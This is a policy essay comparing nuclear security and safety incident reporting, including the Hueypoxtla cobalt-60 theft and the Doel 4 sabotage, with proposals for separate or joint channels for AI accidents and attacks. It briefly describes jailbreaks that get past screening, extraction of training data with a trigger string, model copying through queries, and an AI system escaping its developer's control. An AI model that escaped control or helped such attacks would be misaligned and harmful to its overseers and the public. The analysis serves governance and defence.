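Publicity might also encourage imitators. Most trafficking cases are opportunistic, with little planning or technical skill, and the usual motive is money. Opportunists could easily get the idea from a news story about a stolen source and its supposed black-market price. The IAEA says that attempts to sell radioactive material show that sellers believe there is demand, and nobody knows how many sales succeed. The risk of imitators is a plausible inference, whereas the harm to an undercover operation is easy to trace.

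States are also reluctant to share information that others may publish. When an official reports that a radioactive source was stolen from a badly guarded hospital, most of the benefit goes to other countries, which can look out for it, while the official's own government faces headlines and awkward questions for the minister. Reporting is voluntary, so a promise of confidentiality may decide whether the official reports the theft. That promise has to bind every recipient, because one country's freedom of information law could expose another country's report. ITDB rules therefore forbid a state to publish another state's data without that state's consent. If this argument is right, states would report nothing if their reports weren't restricted, though most participating states report nothing in a given year even with the promise.

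Finally, disclosure is hard to reverse, whereas a government can publish withheld information later. When officials are unsure whether a detail is dangerous, it makes sense for them to start by restricting it.

These reasons are strong while police are still looking for a seller or a site still has a broken alarm, but they are weak for contaminated scrap that a recycling yard found and handed over, and they get weaker with time. The guide recommends that governments review classifications periodically, and it warns that excessive secrecy can conflict with transparency and make the labels less meaningful. It also says that embarrassment is no excuse for failing to report a breach of information security to the authorities, although avoiding embarrassment is one of the benefits the ITDB offers its members.

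Keeping a theft or loss secret can be dangerous when the missing radioactive source could injure anyone who opens it. Mexico warned the public in 2013 after thieves took a truck carrying a powerful medical source, which was later found near Hueypoxtla.

### Where the United States draws the line

The United States keeps information confidential mainly when the details would help an attacker, so some thefts are public. Companies that hold radioactive material must report the loss or theft of more than a set amount to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or to a state regulator. The NRC then normally includes the case in its public event reports.

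A common example is the theft of a gauge for testing soil on building sites from a parked pickup truck. The notice typically gives the company, the town, and the gauge's model and serial number, which could help a scrap dealer or pawnbroker recognise it. The United States also takes part in the ITDB, so the same theft can be public on the NRC's website but restricted in the IAEA's database.

The NRC is much more guarded about how nuclear plants protect themselves. Since 1980, federal law has required it to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of "Safeguards Information", which includes detailed security plans, alarm layouts and armed response arrangements. People who disclose it can face civil or criminal penalties. Plants have to tell the NRC quickly about attacks and serious security failures, and a rule adopted in 2023 sets a 15-minute deadline for reporting hostile action. The NRC withholds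 from the public anything in these reports that would reveal protected details.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC published security inspection findings and performance ratings for power plants alongside the safety results. In October 2001 it took its whole website offline and restored it in stages, leaving out documents that might help an attacker.

In August 2004 the NRC announced that it would stop publishing security inspection findings and ratings for individual plants. That October it temporarily closed its online document library after journalists found sensitive material there, including floor plans of buildings that held radioactive sources.

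The 2004 policy withheld the results of security inspections as well as the details. People living near a plant could still read about a faulty pump, but could no longer learn whether inspectors had found a problem with the guards. The NRC partly reversed this in 2006, when it began to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports. From these letters, the public can learn whether inspectors found a deficiency at a named plant, but not what it was. The NRC also sends Congress a public annual report summarising security inspections across the industry, including mock attacks on plants. A classified version contains the sensitive details.

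## Nuclear events that belong to both systems

Governments report thefts of radioactive material to the ITDB in confidence, but they also publish some of them under INES, the public scale for safety events. A stolen source can burn someone whatever the thief intended, so the theft is a safety problem as well as a crime.

### Theft is included and malice is excluded

The IAEA's rating manual, *INES* (2009), seems to contradict itself on scope. It includes "the loss or theft of radioactive sources or packages", but the next paragraph excludes "security-related events or malicious acts to deliberately expose people to radiation". Theft is a security matter by the IAEA's own definition, so a literal reader could conclude that the manual excludes theft after all.

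The same paragraph limits the scale to the safety aspects of an event, which could resolve the difficulty. On this reading, the person rating a theft considers how much radiation danger it created and ignores the crime.

The manual's worked examples fit this reading. In one, somebody steals a radiography device with a 4 TBq iridium-192 source. The source's activity is 50 times the danger value of 0.08 TBq, which makes it a Category 2 source, and the theft is rated Level 2 while the source is missing. The authorities issue a press release and find the device a day later with its shielding intact. The final rating is Level 1. In another, somebody deliberately opens a package in transit, and its small cobalt-60 source turns up in a delivery truck seven hours later. The rater treats this as inadequate shielding, also at Level 1, and the thief's motive doesn't affect either rating.

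Intent still affects whether the scale covers an event. The manual excludes deliberate exposure of people to radiation, so an event in which a man hides a radioactive source under a colleague's chair to injure her gets no rating. The event can be rated if a thief leaves the source there without knowing what he has taken, even though the colleague receives the same dose. The IAEA's definition of safety is broader than the scale because it covers harm from any cause.

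### The ratings for stolen sources

The manual has a table that rates lost, stolen or found sources by category. A ratio of activity to danger value from 0.01 to 1 means Category 4, from 1 to 10 Category 3, from 10 to 1,000 Category 2, and 1,000 or more Category 1. These are the table's main rows.

| Situation | Category 4 | Category 2 or 3 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen, and still missing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
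| Found, including sources with no known owner | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Missing, then recovered intact in a controlled area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Located and left in a safe or inaccessible place, with no unplanned exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rating table puts loss and theft in the same row, so a source lost in transit gets the same rating as one stolen at gunpoint. When somebody finds the source, the rater reviews the rating and can raise or lower it based on where the source was, what condition it was in, how long it was missing and whom it exposed.

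### The Hueypoxtla theft

At about 2 a.m. on 2 December 2013, armed robbers attacked a driver and his assistant who were resting at a petrol station near Tepojaco, in the Mexican state of Hidalgo. They stole the truck, which was carrying a cobalt-60 source inside part of an old cancer-treatment machine from a hospital in Tijuana to a waste storage site.

The IAEA's *The Radiological Incident in Hueypoxtla* (2022) puts the activity of the source at 95.24 TBq on the day of the theft. Early notices gave 111 TBq. The Mexican regulator, the CNSNS, calculated the lower figure from the 458 TBq recorded in its database for January 2002, allowing for radioactive decay.

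Mexico rated the theft Level 3. The IAEA's account does not show the calculation, but applying the manual's rules gives that level in four steps.

1. **Ratio.** The danger value for cobalt-60 is 0.03 TBq. Dividing 95.24 by 0.03 gives about 3,175.
2. **Category.** The ratio is above 1,000, so this was a Category 1 source. The early figure of 111 TBq gives 3,700 and the same category.
3. **Theft.** A stolen Category 1 source that is still missing is at Level 3, the highest level in the manual's table for lost, stolen and found sources.
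4. **Harm.** The source injured a man who carried it. A non-fatal radiation injury is also enough for Level 3, so the recovery of the source was no reason to lower the rating.

Spending between a few minutes and an hour close to an unshielded source of this strength would probably be fatal.

### What the public learned, and when

The transport company told the CNSNS about the theft at 8:13 a.m., six hours after it happened. At 1 p.m. the federal authorities, seven state governments and Mexico City received a bulletin that gave the health risks, advice for anyone who found the source, and telephone numbers.

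The robbers sold the truck to a scrap dealer that day. Five people at the scrapyard took the machine apart, and one of them, a 16-year-old, became dizzy and vomited. Early on 3 December they dumped the source in a field at Hueypoxtla, without its shielding. A farmworker who had seen them went to look. He picked up a heavy metal cylinder that felt hot, put it on his shoulder and hid it under some straw.

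On 3 December the CNSNS notified the IAEA through USIE, the restricted portal, and told it that a statement had gone to the press. That evening Mexican officials agreed that the CNSNS would inform the IAEA at the same time as the media received a bulletin. They used both the restricted and public channels for an event they already knew was an armed robbery.

By 4 December the media had information on the potential dangers, the precautions to take and the numbers to call. Police found the empty machine part that afternoon and detected high radiation levels in a nearby field. The civil protection agency then lifted its alert, although the source still lay unshielded in the field. Police and soldiers kept people away, and a police robot recovered the source on 10 December.

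Officials also met residents of Hueypoxtla on 4 December. They explained the danger and asked anyone who had been near the source to go to a hospital in Pachuca. Residents had many questions about the radiation and the recovery, and the meeting became so tense that police escorted the officials out of the crowd.

The IAEA issued its own press release on 5 December, naming the town and the radioactive material, giving the material's activity, and stating that the source was out of its shielding. It announced the recovery in a second release on 12 December.

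Mexico did not post its INES form on USIE until 10 August 2015, 20 months after the theft. The warning had reached the public through bulletins, the press and local officials, with no contribution from INES.

### Whether the publicity helped

Mexican officials accepted the risk that a public notice could tell criminals where to find a strong source, and the IAEA thinks the publicity helped. According to its 2022 account, the people involved in the theft learned of the danger and immediately got rid of the truck and the device, and a member of the public who recognised the machine part contacted the authorities.

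The chronology only partly supports this. The people at the scrapyard dumped the source early on 3 December, and the IAEA records no public statement before that date and does not give the hour of the first one. One of the people at the scrapyard was already ill, which could have been enough to warn them. The farmworker told police about a suspicious metal object behind his house, but the police had already come to the area because soldiers had reported a similar truck there.

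If the publicity did frighten them into disposing of the source, it also did harm, because they left it in a field where somebody picked it up. Warnings can protect people who might come across a source, but they may also encourage whoever has it to abandon it somewhere more dangerous, which is a reason to tell people how to hand a source over safely. It is hard to see how saying nothing publicly would have protected the farmworker.

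### Who was exposed

Investigators identified 59 people who might have been near the source in the field. They ruled out 37 who had not been there at the relevant times and estimated doses for the other 22. A laboratory then tested ten of those 22, and later tested five more people who had reportedly taken the machine apart.

Two people had received more than 500 millisieverts, a limit for workers that Mexico applied here because it had no emergency limit for the public. One was the farmworker, who had injuries to his left shoulder and right leg, and the other was from the group that had handled the machine. The emergency workers received less than 3 millisieverts on average and about 20 at most.

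### What the IAEA published nine years later

The IAEA's 2022 account describes the transport company's security failures in detail. The driver and his assistant had stopped overnight at a petrol station, which their company's licence did not allow. Neither was registered to work with radiation, the truck was not authorised to carry the source, and nobody had provided any security for it. The truck's side warning signs were not visible. The CNSNS concluded that the theft would very probably not have happened if the company had followed the rules on security, stops and labelling.

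The account also reports how the police found the suspects, what the suspects told them and the charges against seven people. In the ITDB, details like these would belong in Part 2 of the notification form, which a state can withhold from other governments.

The delay had removed much of the risk of publishing them. The CNSNS had cancelled the company's licence and fined it in 2014, and Mexico had adopted national rules for transporting radioactive material in 2017. The account was still useful because hospitals and carriers in other countries move similar machines.

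### The same theft in the ITDB

Under the ITDB's current groups, the theft would probably have started in Group II, because nobody knew at first what the robbers wanted. It would have moved to Group III if investigators had concluded that the robbers were after the truck. The sale to a scrap dealer suggests they were, although prosecutors also charged them with stealing the machine part and the source.

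There is no public ITDB entry for the theft, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mexico reported it or how the IAEA classified it. The INES form and the IAEA's account made the place, the danger and the injuries public, whereas an ITDB report would have added one incident to a total for 2013.

Mexico often rates thefts on INES. Laka's list of 30 Mexican events from 2010 to 2024 includes 16 others with "stolen" in the title, 13 of them at Level 1, two at Level 2 and one at Level 0. The titles name cities, roads and types of device. The CNSNS evidently does not think the ITDB's confidentiality prevents it from publishing a theft through another channel. It has no reason to think so, because the ITDB's rules restrict what a state may do with other countries' data.

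### A theft and twelve military strikes

More than half of the 24 entries on the IAEA's public NEWS page on 17 November 2026 concerned deliberate acts, although it is a safety page. Twelve were reports from Iran of military strikes on or near nuclear, radiation and industrial sites, and one was a new theft in Mexico.

The Mexican theft began as an accident. On 7 November a truck belonging to the country's nuclear research institute overturned in the state of Tlaxcala, and passers-by took containers of radioactive medical material from the wreck. They apparently did not know what they were taking, according to El Punto Crítico's *Activan alerta en siete estados por robo de material radiactivo* (2026). Quadratín Edomex's *Alertan a Edomex por robo de 9 cajas con material radiactivo* (2026) reported that nine boxes were taken and that the authorities classed the risk as low.

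Authorities in the neighbouring state of Hidalgo had a preventive alert in place that same day, according to Quadratín Hidalgo's *Buscan en 7 estados cargamento de material radiactivo robado en Tlaxcala* (2026). The NEWS entry followed on 10 November, rated Level 1. That is below the IAEA's usual reporting threshold, so Mexico may have published more than it needed to. If Mexico had reported the crash publicly and the looting confidentially, people nearby would have known about an overturned truck but not about the boxes they might come across.

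The Iranian reports, by contrast, concern strikes in March and April 2026, most of which Iran's nuclear regulator explicitly attributes to Israel and the United States. Four describe projectiles that hit the grounds of the Bushehr nuclear power plant or landed nearby. Two concern the Natanz nuclear facility, one a uranium processing plant, and one a plant that sterilises products with gamma rays. The remaining four concern steelworks and petrochemical sites that use radioactive sources in measuring equipment.

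None of the 12 has an INES rating. Iran's regulator may have left them unrated because the manual excludes security events, or because it saw too little radiation danger to rate. An unrated report is still compatible with the IAEA's guidance, since a strike near a reactor attracts international interest, which the guidance treats as a reason to report an event even if the scale does not apply to it.

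Iran also reported quickly. Ten of its 12 reports appeared on the date listed for the event, one appeared a day later and one a week later. Reports on most of the rated events took far longer to appear.

A state that reports attacks in this way can tell people at home and in neighbouring countries whether radiation levels have risen, which is an ordinary safety purpose. It can also put its version of events before foreign governments and journalists. In its report on Natanz dated 1 March, the regulator wrote that attacks on nuclear facilities violate international law, which is an accusation, not information about radiation. Iran could publish this on an IAEA website without the agency's endorsement because the IAEA leaves responsibility for the content with the reporting country.

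The usual reasons for keeping security incidents confidential are weak here. Iran had no undercover investigation to protect, and the attackers already knew about the strikes. Its reports do name industrial sites that hold radioactive sources, and a statement that a strike caused no damage may help the attacker plan another. Iran evidently decided that the benefits of publicity outweighed these risks. A government that has lost material through its own carelessness would often keep the loss confidential to avoid embarrassment.

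### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone opened a valve by hand at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine, which generates electricity. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The reactor shut down automatically, but the turbine ran dry and its shaft seized.

BRF, a Belgian public broadcaster, reported that the culprit had also turned the valve's sign so that it still read "closed". The broadcaster put the cost of repairs and lost production at almost 140 million euros.

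Within a week of the leak, the Belgian nuclear regulator, FANC, publicly attributed it to a probable "voluntary manual intervention", according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). FANC added that workers and the public had not been in danger, and that it was working with the public prosecutor. NS Energy reported that the plant's owner had confirmed that somebody had tampered with the system for draining the oil.

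In December FANC's director, Jan Bens, told a parliamentary subcommittee that it was sabotage and that investigators had not ruled out any explanation. The subcommittee's report, *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales* (Dierick, 2015), includes his evidence. He listed some of the new security measures, including a rule that two people must check every operation, more cameras and a new badge system, and said FANC would not make the others public.

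Neither Bens nor World Nuclear News gave an INES level for the sabotage, although Bens gave a Level 0 rating for an explosion in a diesel generator's exhaust at the Tihange plant a month earlier. FANC may have rated the sabotage, but if so, the rating was not prominent in public reports.

The sabotage may have been left unrated because of the exclusion of security-related events, or because the manual leaves out faults that affect only a turbine. The turbine exclusion applies only if the fault does not affect the reactor while it is running, and at Doel the reactor shut down. An accidental leak with the same result could probably have been rated, though at a very low level. Mexico gave Level 0 to a reactor shutdown that followed a generator failure at its Laguna Verde plant in 2011, according to Laka's list.

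Laka lists an earlier event at Doel 4, in March 2011, with a much higher rating of Level 2. An emergency pump that supplies water to the reactor's cooling system had the wrong setting. It is reasonable for a radiation safety scale to treat that as more serious than a ruined turbine.

But the damage to the turbine does not reflect a further safety concern, that an employee willing to drain its oil might also be able to disable several safety systems. Such an employee could be a common cause of failure, much like the faulty batch of parts at Cofrentes. The Spanish regulator added a level to that event's INES rating because the batch might have disabled eight valves together. The INES rules for common causes cover faults in equipment and procedures, and the exclusion of malicious acts leaves little room to count a saboteur.

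The police never found the culprit. Investigators could not narrow down the suspects because too many people had access to the area and there were too few cameras. The case closed in 2022. Two years later the energy expert Alex Polfliet published a book arguing that the plant had a security problem. He wrote that there had been two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before the oil leak. BRF called some of his questions legitimate but noted that his evidence did not prove terrorism.

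The ITDB would not have filled the gap, because no radioactive material was missing at Doel. The sabotage of the nuclear power plant seems to have fallen outside both systems, and the public learned about it from the regulator, the owner, parliament and the press.

### Sorting by consequence and by intent

In these cases, officials could usually judge the danger sooner than the motive. On the day of the Hueypoxtla theft, the CNSNS could look up the source and determine that it was in the most dangerous category. The robbers' motive only started to become clear after the first arrests four days later. If Mexico had waited to learn it before deciding whether to warn the public, the warning would have come after the farmworker had carried the source. At Doel, the owner and the regulator recognised a deliberate act within days, but the motive is still unknown more than a decade later.

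This uncertainty is tolerable in the ITDB because the same access rules apply to all three groups, so moving an incident from one group to another does not expose a secret. Mistakes would do more harm in a system that published reports of accidents and restricted reports of attacks. An official who mistook an attack for an accident might publish details that help the attacker, and one who mistook an accident for an attack might withhold a warning.

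Sorting by consequence has a different weakness. The sabotage at Doel did no radiological harm, so a safety scale barely reflects how worrying it was. The same would be true of a thief who got through every barrier at a store of radioactive material but left with nothing. A consequence scale can account for weakened protection, as INES does for equipment, but somebody has to decide that a hostile employee or a broken fence counts as weakened protection.

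Mexico and Belgium dealt with these problems by dividing the details of an event between public and confidential channels, instead of assigning the whole event to one. Mexico announced the danger and the location at once, and the full account of the security failures came out years later. Belgium announced the sabotage and some of the new precautions but kept the rest secret. This approach gives officials considerable discretion. Belgians could learn that their nuclear plants had new cameras and badges, but had to take the regulator's word that the undisclosed measures were adequate.

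## The case for separate channels for AI accidents and AI security incidents

Mexican officials had to judge for themselves how much to publish about a stolen radiation source. People who want separate channels for AI would decide more of what to publish in advance, by including separate questions about attacks on the reporting form and sending reports of attacks to separate recipients.

Sean McGregor and Kathrin Grosse make this case in *When it comes to AI incidents*, listed on the OECD's AI policy site and dated 25 August 2025. McGregor works at the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, and Grosse studies AI security at IBM.

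### What security teams need to know

One of McGregor and Grosse's examples is a facial recognition system that fails to recognise people with certain features as human. The failure is unintentional, and to fix it the developer needs to know whom the system fails and how badly. If the same technology runs a home security camera, however, intruders might learn to alter their faces so that it overlooks them. The people who have to stop the intruders need facts that most accident reports don't include or require: how easy the disguise is, how many others know about it, how common the camera is, and whether other products contain the same parts.

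Asking everyone security questions would also cause problems. Someone reporting a robot injury or a human rights violation would have to document an attack that never happened, and McGregor and Grosse fear that the important facts would get lost.

Grosse and colleagues regard security as a part of safety that also involves an adversary. Their argument is about what data each kind of report needs and who should receive it. They don't argue that accident reports must be public, but most collections of AI incidents already draw on public information. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections and found that five used public sources such as news and research papers, while only one concentrated on attacks on AI systems. Grosse also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't independent support.

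### The common OECD form

McGregor and Grosse want to change the reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system is related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The OECD wants countries to use the same fields so they can compare and exchange reports, while keeping their own laws on who must report.

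The OECD team began with 88 possible fields from four sources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, its product recall portal, and its monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others they thought essential. None of the sources was a system for reporting cyberattacks, which helps explain the gap that security specialists complain about.

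The form has no field for how an attacker got in, which weakness the attacker used, or which other systems share it. But a person filling it in can select "intentional misuse" and describe how somebody misused the system, so Bieringer and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they say that no field focuses on attackers or on their ability to exploit a weakness.

The form has an optional field for the steps needed to reproduce the incident. Those steps help the developer find the fault after an accident, but after an attack they are instructions for repeating it. The OECD plans to let anyone submit reports to its public monitor. A careful person reporting an attack there would leave the field blank, so security teams would not get the information they most need.

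### Two remedies and an escalation path

McGregor and Grosse propose two remedies. The first is to state plainly that the OECD form does not cover security incidents and leave those to separate procedures. The second is to add an extension to the form. Everyone would complete the common fields, and anyone reporting an attack would also have to complete security fields, such as the type of weakness. They prefer the extension because it builds on a form that many countries have already agreed on. It would also keep harm from attacks in the same statistics as harm from accidents.

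Standards bodies are moving towards the extension. ETSI, a European standards organisation, reports in its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) that it found a "basic bifurcation" between the information that AI safety and AI security require. A companion standard, *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), turns the OECD's fields into a standard data record, with one field for intentionality. The third part of the series is a separate "Security Container". Under the framework, whoever holds a collection of reports decides how to share it, so the standard allows a restricted channel but does not create one.

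Some security problems will first be reported as accidents. Bieringer and colleagues mention a known problem in which a particular string of text makes a language model repeat sensitive training data. A customer who typed such a string by chance would reasonably report an accident. If the published report included the string, anybody could use it to extract the data. McGregor and Grosse call for clear "escalation paths" from safety reporting to security reporting, since it is often uncertain whether an incident has exposed a weakness. Such a path works only if somebody with security knowledge reads accident reports before publication.

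They describe only how a report moves into the restricted channel. At Hueypoxtla, the authorities had to do the opposite and turn a report of an armed robbery into a public warning within hours. An AI reporting system with no route out of the restricted channel would collect facts that the public could safely know, and nobody would be responsible for releasing them.

### When to disclose a weakness

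The rule behind the proposal comes from ordinary software. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker in private, then waits an agreed time before publishing so that the maker can write a fix. Publication lets users protect themselves, but it also informs attackers who didn't know about the flaw. If many attackers already know about it, publishing tells them little, and the maker should warn everyone. McGregor and Grosse say that if very few people know about it, there is more reason to keep it secret until users can install a fix.

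*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) defines a "disclosure gap" as the number of days between a vendor's reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and the flaw's publication. Keeping the flaw secret from the public during that time is useful only if attackers don't find it too, and AI makes it more likely that they will. By the study's count, 17.3% of the flaws published from January 2024 to September 2026 were of the kind that makes up most documented AI discoveries.

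Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports an expert's warning that AI can turn a newly released fix into a working attack in 30 minutes by identifying the flaw the fix repaired. That suggests much shorter waits before disclosure. But AI has also greatly increased the number of flaws that companies have to repair, and Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the balance between finding flaws and repairing them is changing. Companies with many flaws to repair will want more time, even though secrecy is becoming less reliable.

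AI models pose a harder problem, because many of their weaknesses have no dependable fix. Developers can train a model to refuse one set of malicious inputs, but attackers then look for inputs that the training missed. Keeping weaknesses secret until they are fixed could therefore mean keeping some secret forever. Bieringer and colleagues call this an open question. As a partial answer, they propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which gives developers time to restrict access or add other defences.

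McGregor and Grosse also point out that the general types of attack on AI are already public and work against almost any model. They think reports should concentrate on which attacks people actually use. By their own rule, an organisation could then publish the type of attack at once and restrict only the details needed to carry it out.

The disclosure rule therefore gives only partial support to separate channels. It depends on what attackers know and whether a fix exists, neither of which depends on whether the event was an accident. An attack that used a well-known trick can be made public immediately, while an accident that exposed an obscure weakness should stay confidential for a time. The rule is a much better reason to restrict certain fields of a report than to restrict every report of an attack.

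### Who would receive the security reports

McGregor and Grosse do not say who should receive reports. The obvious recipient is the company whose product has the weakness, but many companies are not ready to receive them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting weaknesses and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security.

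The largest developers have their own restricted channel. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks.

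Others want an outside body. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* proposes a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The clearinghouse would assess each jailbreak and alert the affected developers, and the public would hear about it when that was safe. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body that receives reports, checks them, and publishes sensitive material only as totals or not at all. It would be much like the ITDB, but could also give selected researchers access.

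Support for restricted sharing is broad, but it does not clearly extend to separating accidents from attacks. In a guide to incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues warn that sharing information about active security threats before they are fixed is dangerous. They also cite a 2023 expert survey in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. In the same survey, 92% of 38 respondents agreed that developers should share security information among themselves. Neither question was directly about telling the public, so the survey does not establish that experts want accident reports to be more open than security reports.

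### A stolen model in both channels

An invented case shows how the extension might work. An attacker steals a contractor's password at an AI company, exploits an unknown flaw in the company's storage software, and copies the weights of its newest model over nine nights. On 1 June an engineer notices the unusual traffic. In this example, the country's cyber security agency receives the security fields, and a public register shows the common fields.

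| Date | Restricted channel | Public channel |
|---|---|---|
| **1 June** | The company tells the agency which weights the attacker copied, how he got in and where he sent them | Nothing |
| **2 June** | The agency tells the software's maker about the flaw, and tells other AI developers what signs to look for | Nothing |
| **5 June** | A second developer finds the same signs on its own network and shuts the attacker out | Nothing |
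| **20 June** | The AI developers confirm that they have installed the maker's fix | The maker publishes the flaw and the fix, without naming the AI company |
| **1 July** | Police continue to look for the thief | The register shows that someone copied the weights of a named model, but not how |
| **October** | The agency links a series of frauds to the stolen model | Victims report the frauds as ordinary AI incidents |

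In this case, the restricted channel helps the second developer keep its weights. If the company had published everything on 1 June, other attackers could have used the flaw for almost three weeks before there was a fix.

The month's delay in announcing the theft is harder to justify. The disclosure rule covers the flaw in the storage software, and announcing only that someone had copied the weights would not reveal that flaw. Banks could have used the month to prepare for more convincing frauds. The company or the agency would need another reason for silence, such as a police operation that the news would ruin.

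It is also unclear whether the theft belongs on the OECD form. The OECD defines an AI incident as one where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Stealing a file is not obviously any of these, although the OECD does count breaches of intellectual property rights as harm. A strict reading of the definition might keep the theft off the public register until somebody used the stolen model to hurt people.

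The thief could also have obtained a similar model without breaking in. An attacker can make a rough copy of a model by sending it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Bieringer and colleagues say that practitioners tend to treat this as the same thing as copying a file, because both end with a leaked model. But when the model is copied through questions, there is no storage flaw to fix and the method is already public. Other developers would need to know which accounts sent the questions and what pattern the questions followed. An extension with fields for the attacker's method would distinguish the two methods.

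### Ortega's national security regime

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposes a separate legal system in the United States for the most dangerous events. Ortega models it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

A developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced AI system to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose unacceptable risks to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose the developer has claimed that its system cannot help someone without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure. If such a person then uses the system's guidance in an attack on an electricity substation,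 the claim is false and the developer would have to report the event, even if the attack fails.

Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. He argues that staff would struggle to judge that during an emergency, but could compare an event with claims already written down. Developers could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega recognises this problem and suggests that the government review each document before release to check that it includes certain broad claims.

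The developer would have to notify "a government agency" immediately, and within 24 hours at most. Ortega does not say which one. The first report would describe what led to the incident, its effects and what the developer had done about it. The agency could then:

- coordinate an emergency response with companies and other parts of government
- obtain documents, records of the system's use and some access to its internal workings, to find the cause
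- require all relevant developers to change their safety and security procedures.

In Ortega's worked example, a developer discovers that someone has used its system to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer telephones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins to look for the cause and finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past the software that screens requests. It then requires developers to test their systems against similar jailbreaks before release.

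This gives other developers the benefit of the report without necessarily telling them whose system failed. But Ortega doesn't say whether the agency may publish a report, must keep it secret or should eventually release a summary. His nuclear precedents don't settle the question, because the American nuclear regulator publishes many of the reports it receives, including one he cites about a containment building that was out of action for eight hours at a Connecticut plant in 2024.

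The regime also doesn't separate accidents from attacks. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would weaken the national security case just as a malicious user would, and both reports would go to the same agency. Ortega separates grave threats from everything else, while McGregor and Grosse draw a different line.

The theft in the invented example would probably count as an incident if the company had already released the model. The company's argument for safety would rest partly on its screening of requests, and a thief running his own copy could leave the screening out. If the model was still unreleased, there would be no national security case for the theft to weaken. Ortega concentrates on systems in public use, although he says developers could in principle write such documents for systems they use only internally. Unless they did, his regime could miss the theft of a developer's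 most capable model.

### Which nuclear reasons for secrecy survive

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Ortega's. Critics of the comparison often point out that nuclear material is physical and AI is software. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Each reason for keeping nuclear thefts confidential can be tested this way.

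Recovery is the reason for sharing reports that applies least to AI, because a developer cannot recall weights that somebody has copied. Sharing the report can still help catch the thief or remove copies offered for sale, but those benefits are smaller and less certain than recovering a radiation source.

The total number of thefts, which is roughly what the public gets from the ITDB, would also be a less useful measure of danger for AI than it is for radioactive material. A radiation source can be in only one place, so a register of missing sources gives some idea of how many are outside official control, whereas one theft of model weights can lead to any number of working copies.

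Disclosing details of a security incident can also help the next attacker in the case of AI, and in the short term this risk is more serious than in the nuclear case. A description of a broken fence mainly endangers one site, and a thief has to travel there. Thousands of organisations may run the same flawed software, and an attacker can reach them from anywhere. But they can all install a fix within weeks, whereas a nuclear site may need months to rebuild its defences. Secrecy about a software flaw should therefore be stricter at first and end sooner. Nuclear practice offers little guidance on weaknesses in AI models that nobody can fix, since a government can usually repair a fence or move the nuclear material.

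Protecting an investigation is still a good reason for secrecy, at least until the thief knows that the police are after him.

Governments also worry that a notice will lead criminals to missing material. For stolen weights, that worry applies mainly to publishing the address of a copy that anyone could download. Reporting the theft alone would not tell a criminal where to find the file. The public has less need of an urgent warning, because weights cannot burn someone who handles them, as radioactive material can. But a recovery operation does not end the danger, so people have a reason to know about the theft for as long as the model remains capable of serious harm.

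The arguments about embarrassment and the difficulty of withdrawing a published detail apply to AI just as they do to nuclear security, because neither depends on whether the stolen thing is physical.

History gives reason not to rely on secrecy for long. Hatz describes research on the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed, with limited or ambiguous success. Other researchers in her review stress that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. Weapons research is a far more valuable target for spies than most incident reports, but a report on how somebody stole an advanced model could still be worth stealing.

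The need for trust would also limit who could join an AI channel. Hatz summarises a study of nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Nuclear traffickers mostly seem to want money, but the thief of an advanced AI model might be working for a government. If that government belonged to the channel, it would receive the victim's account of how the theft was discovered and which defences had failed. An international channel for AI thefts would probably have to start with far fewer members than the ITDB, or leave those details out.

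## The case for one confidential report covering accidents and attacks

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government office. None of these laws gives attacks the separate treatment that McGregor and Grosse want. Developers must report accidents, loss of control over a model and at least some thefts of model weights through the same channel, and the office does not have to publish individual reports.

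### Two reporting duties in the EU

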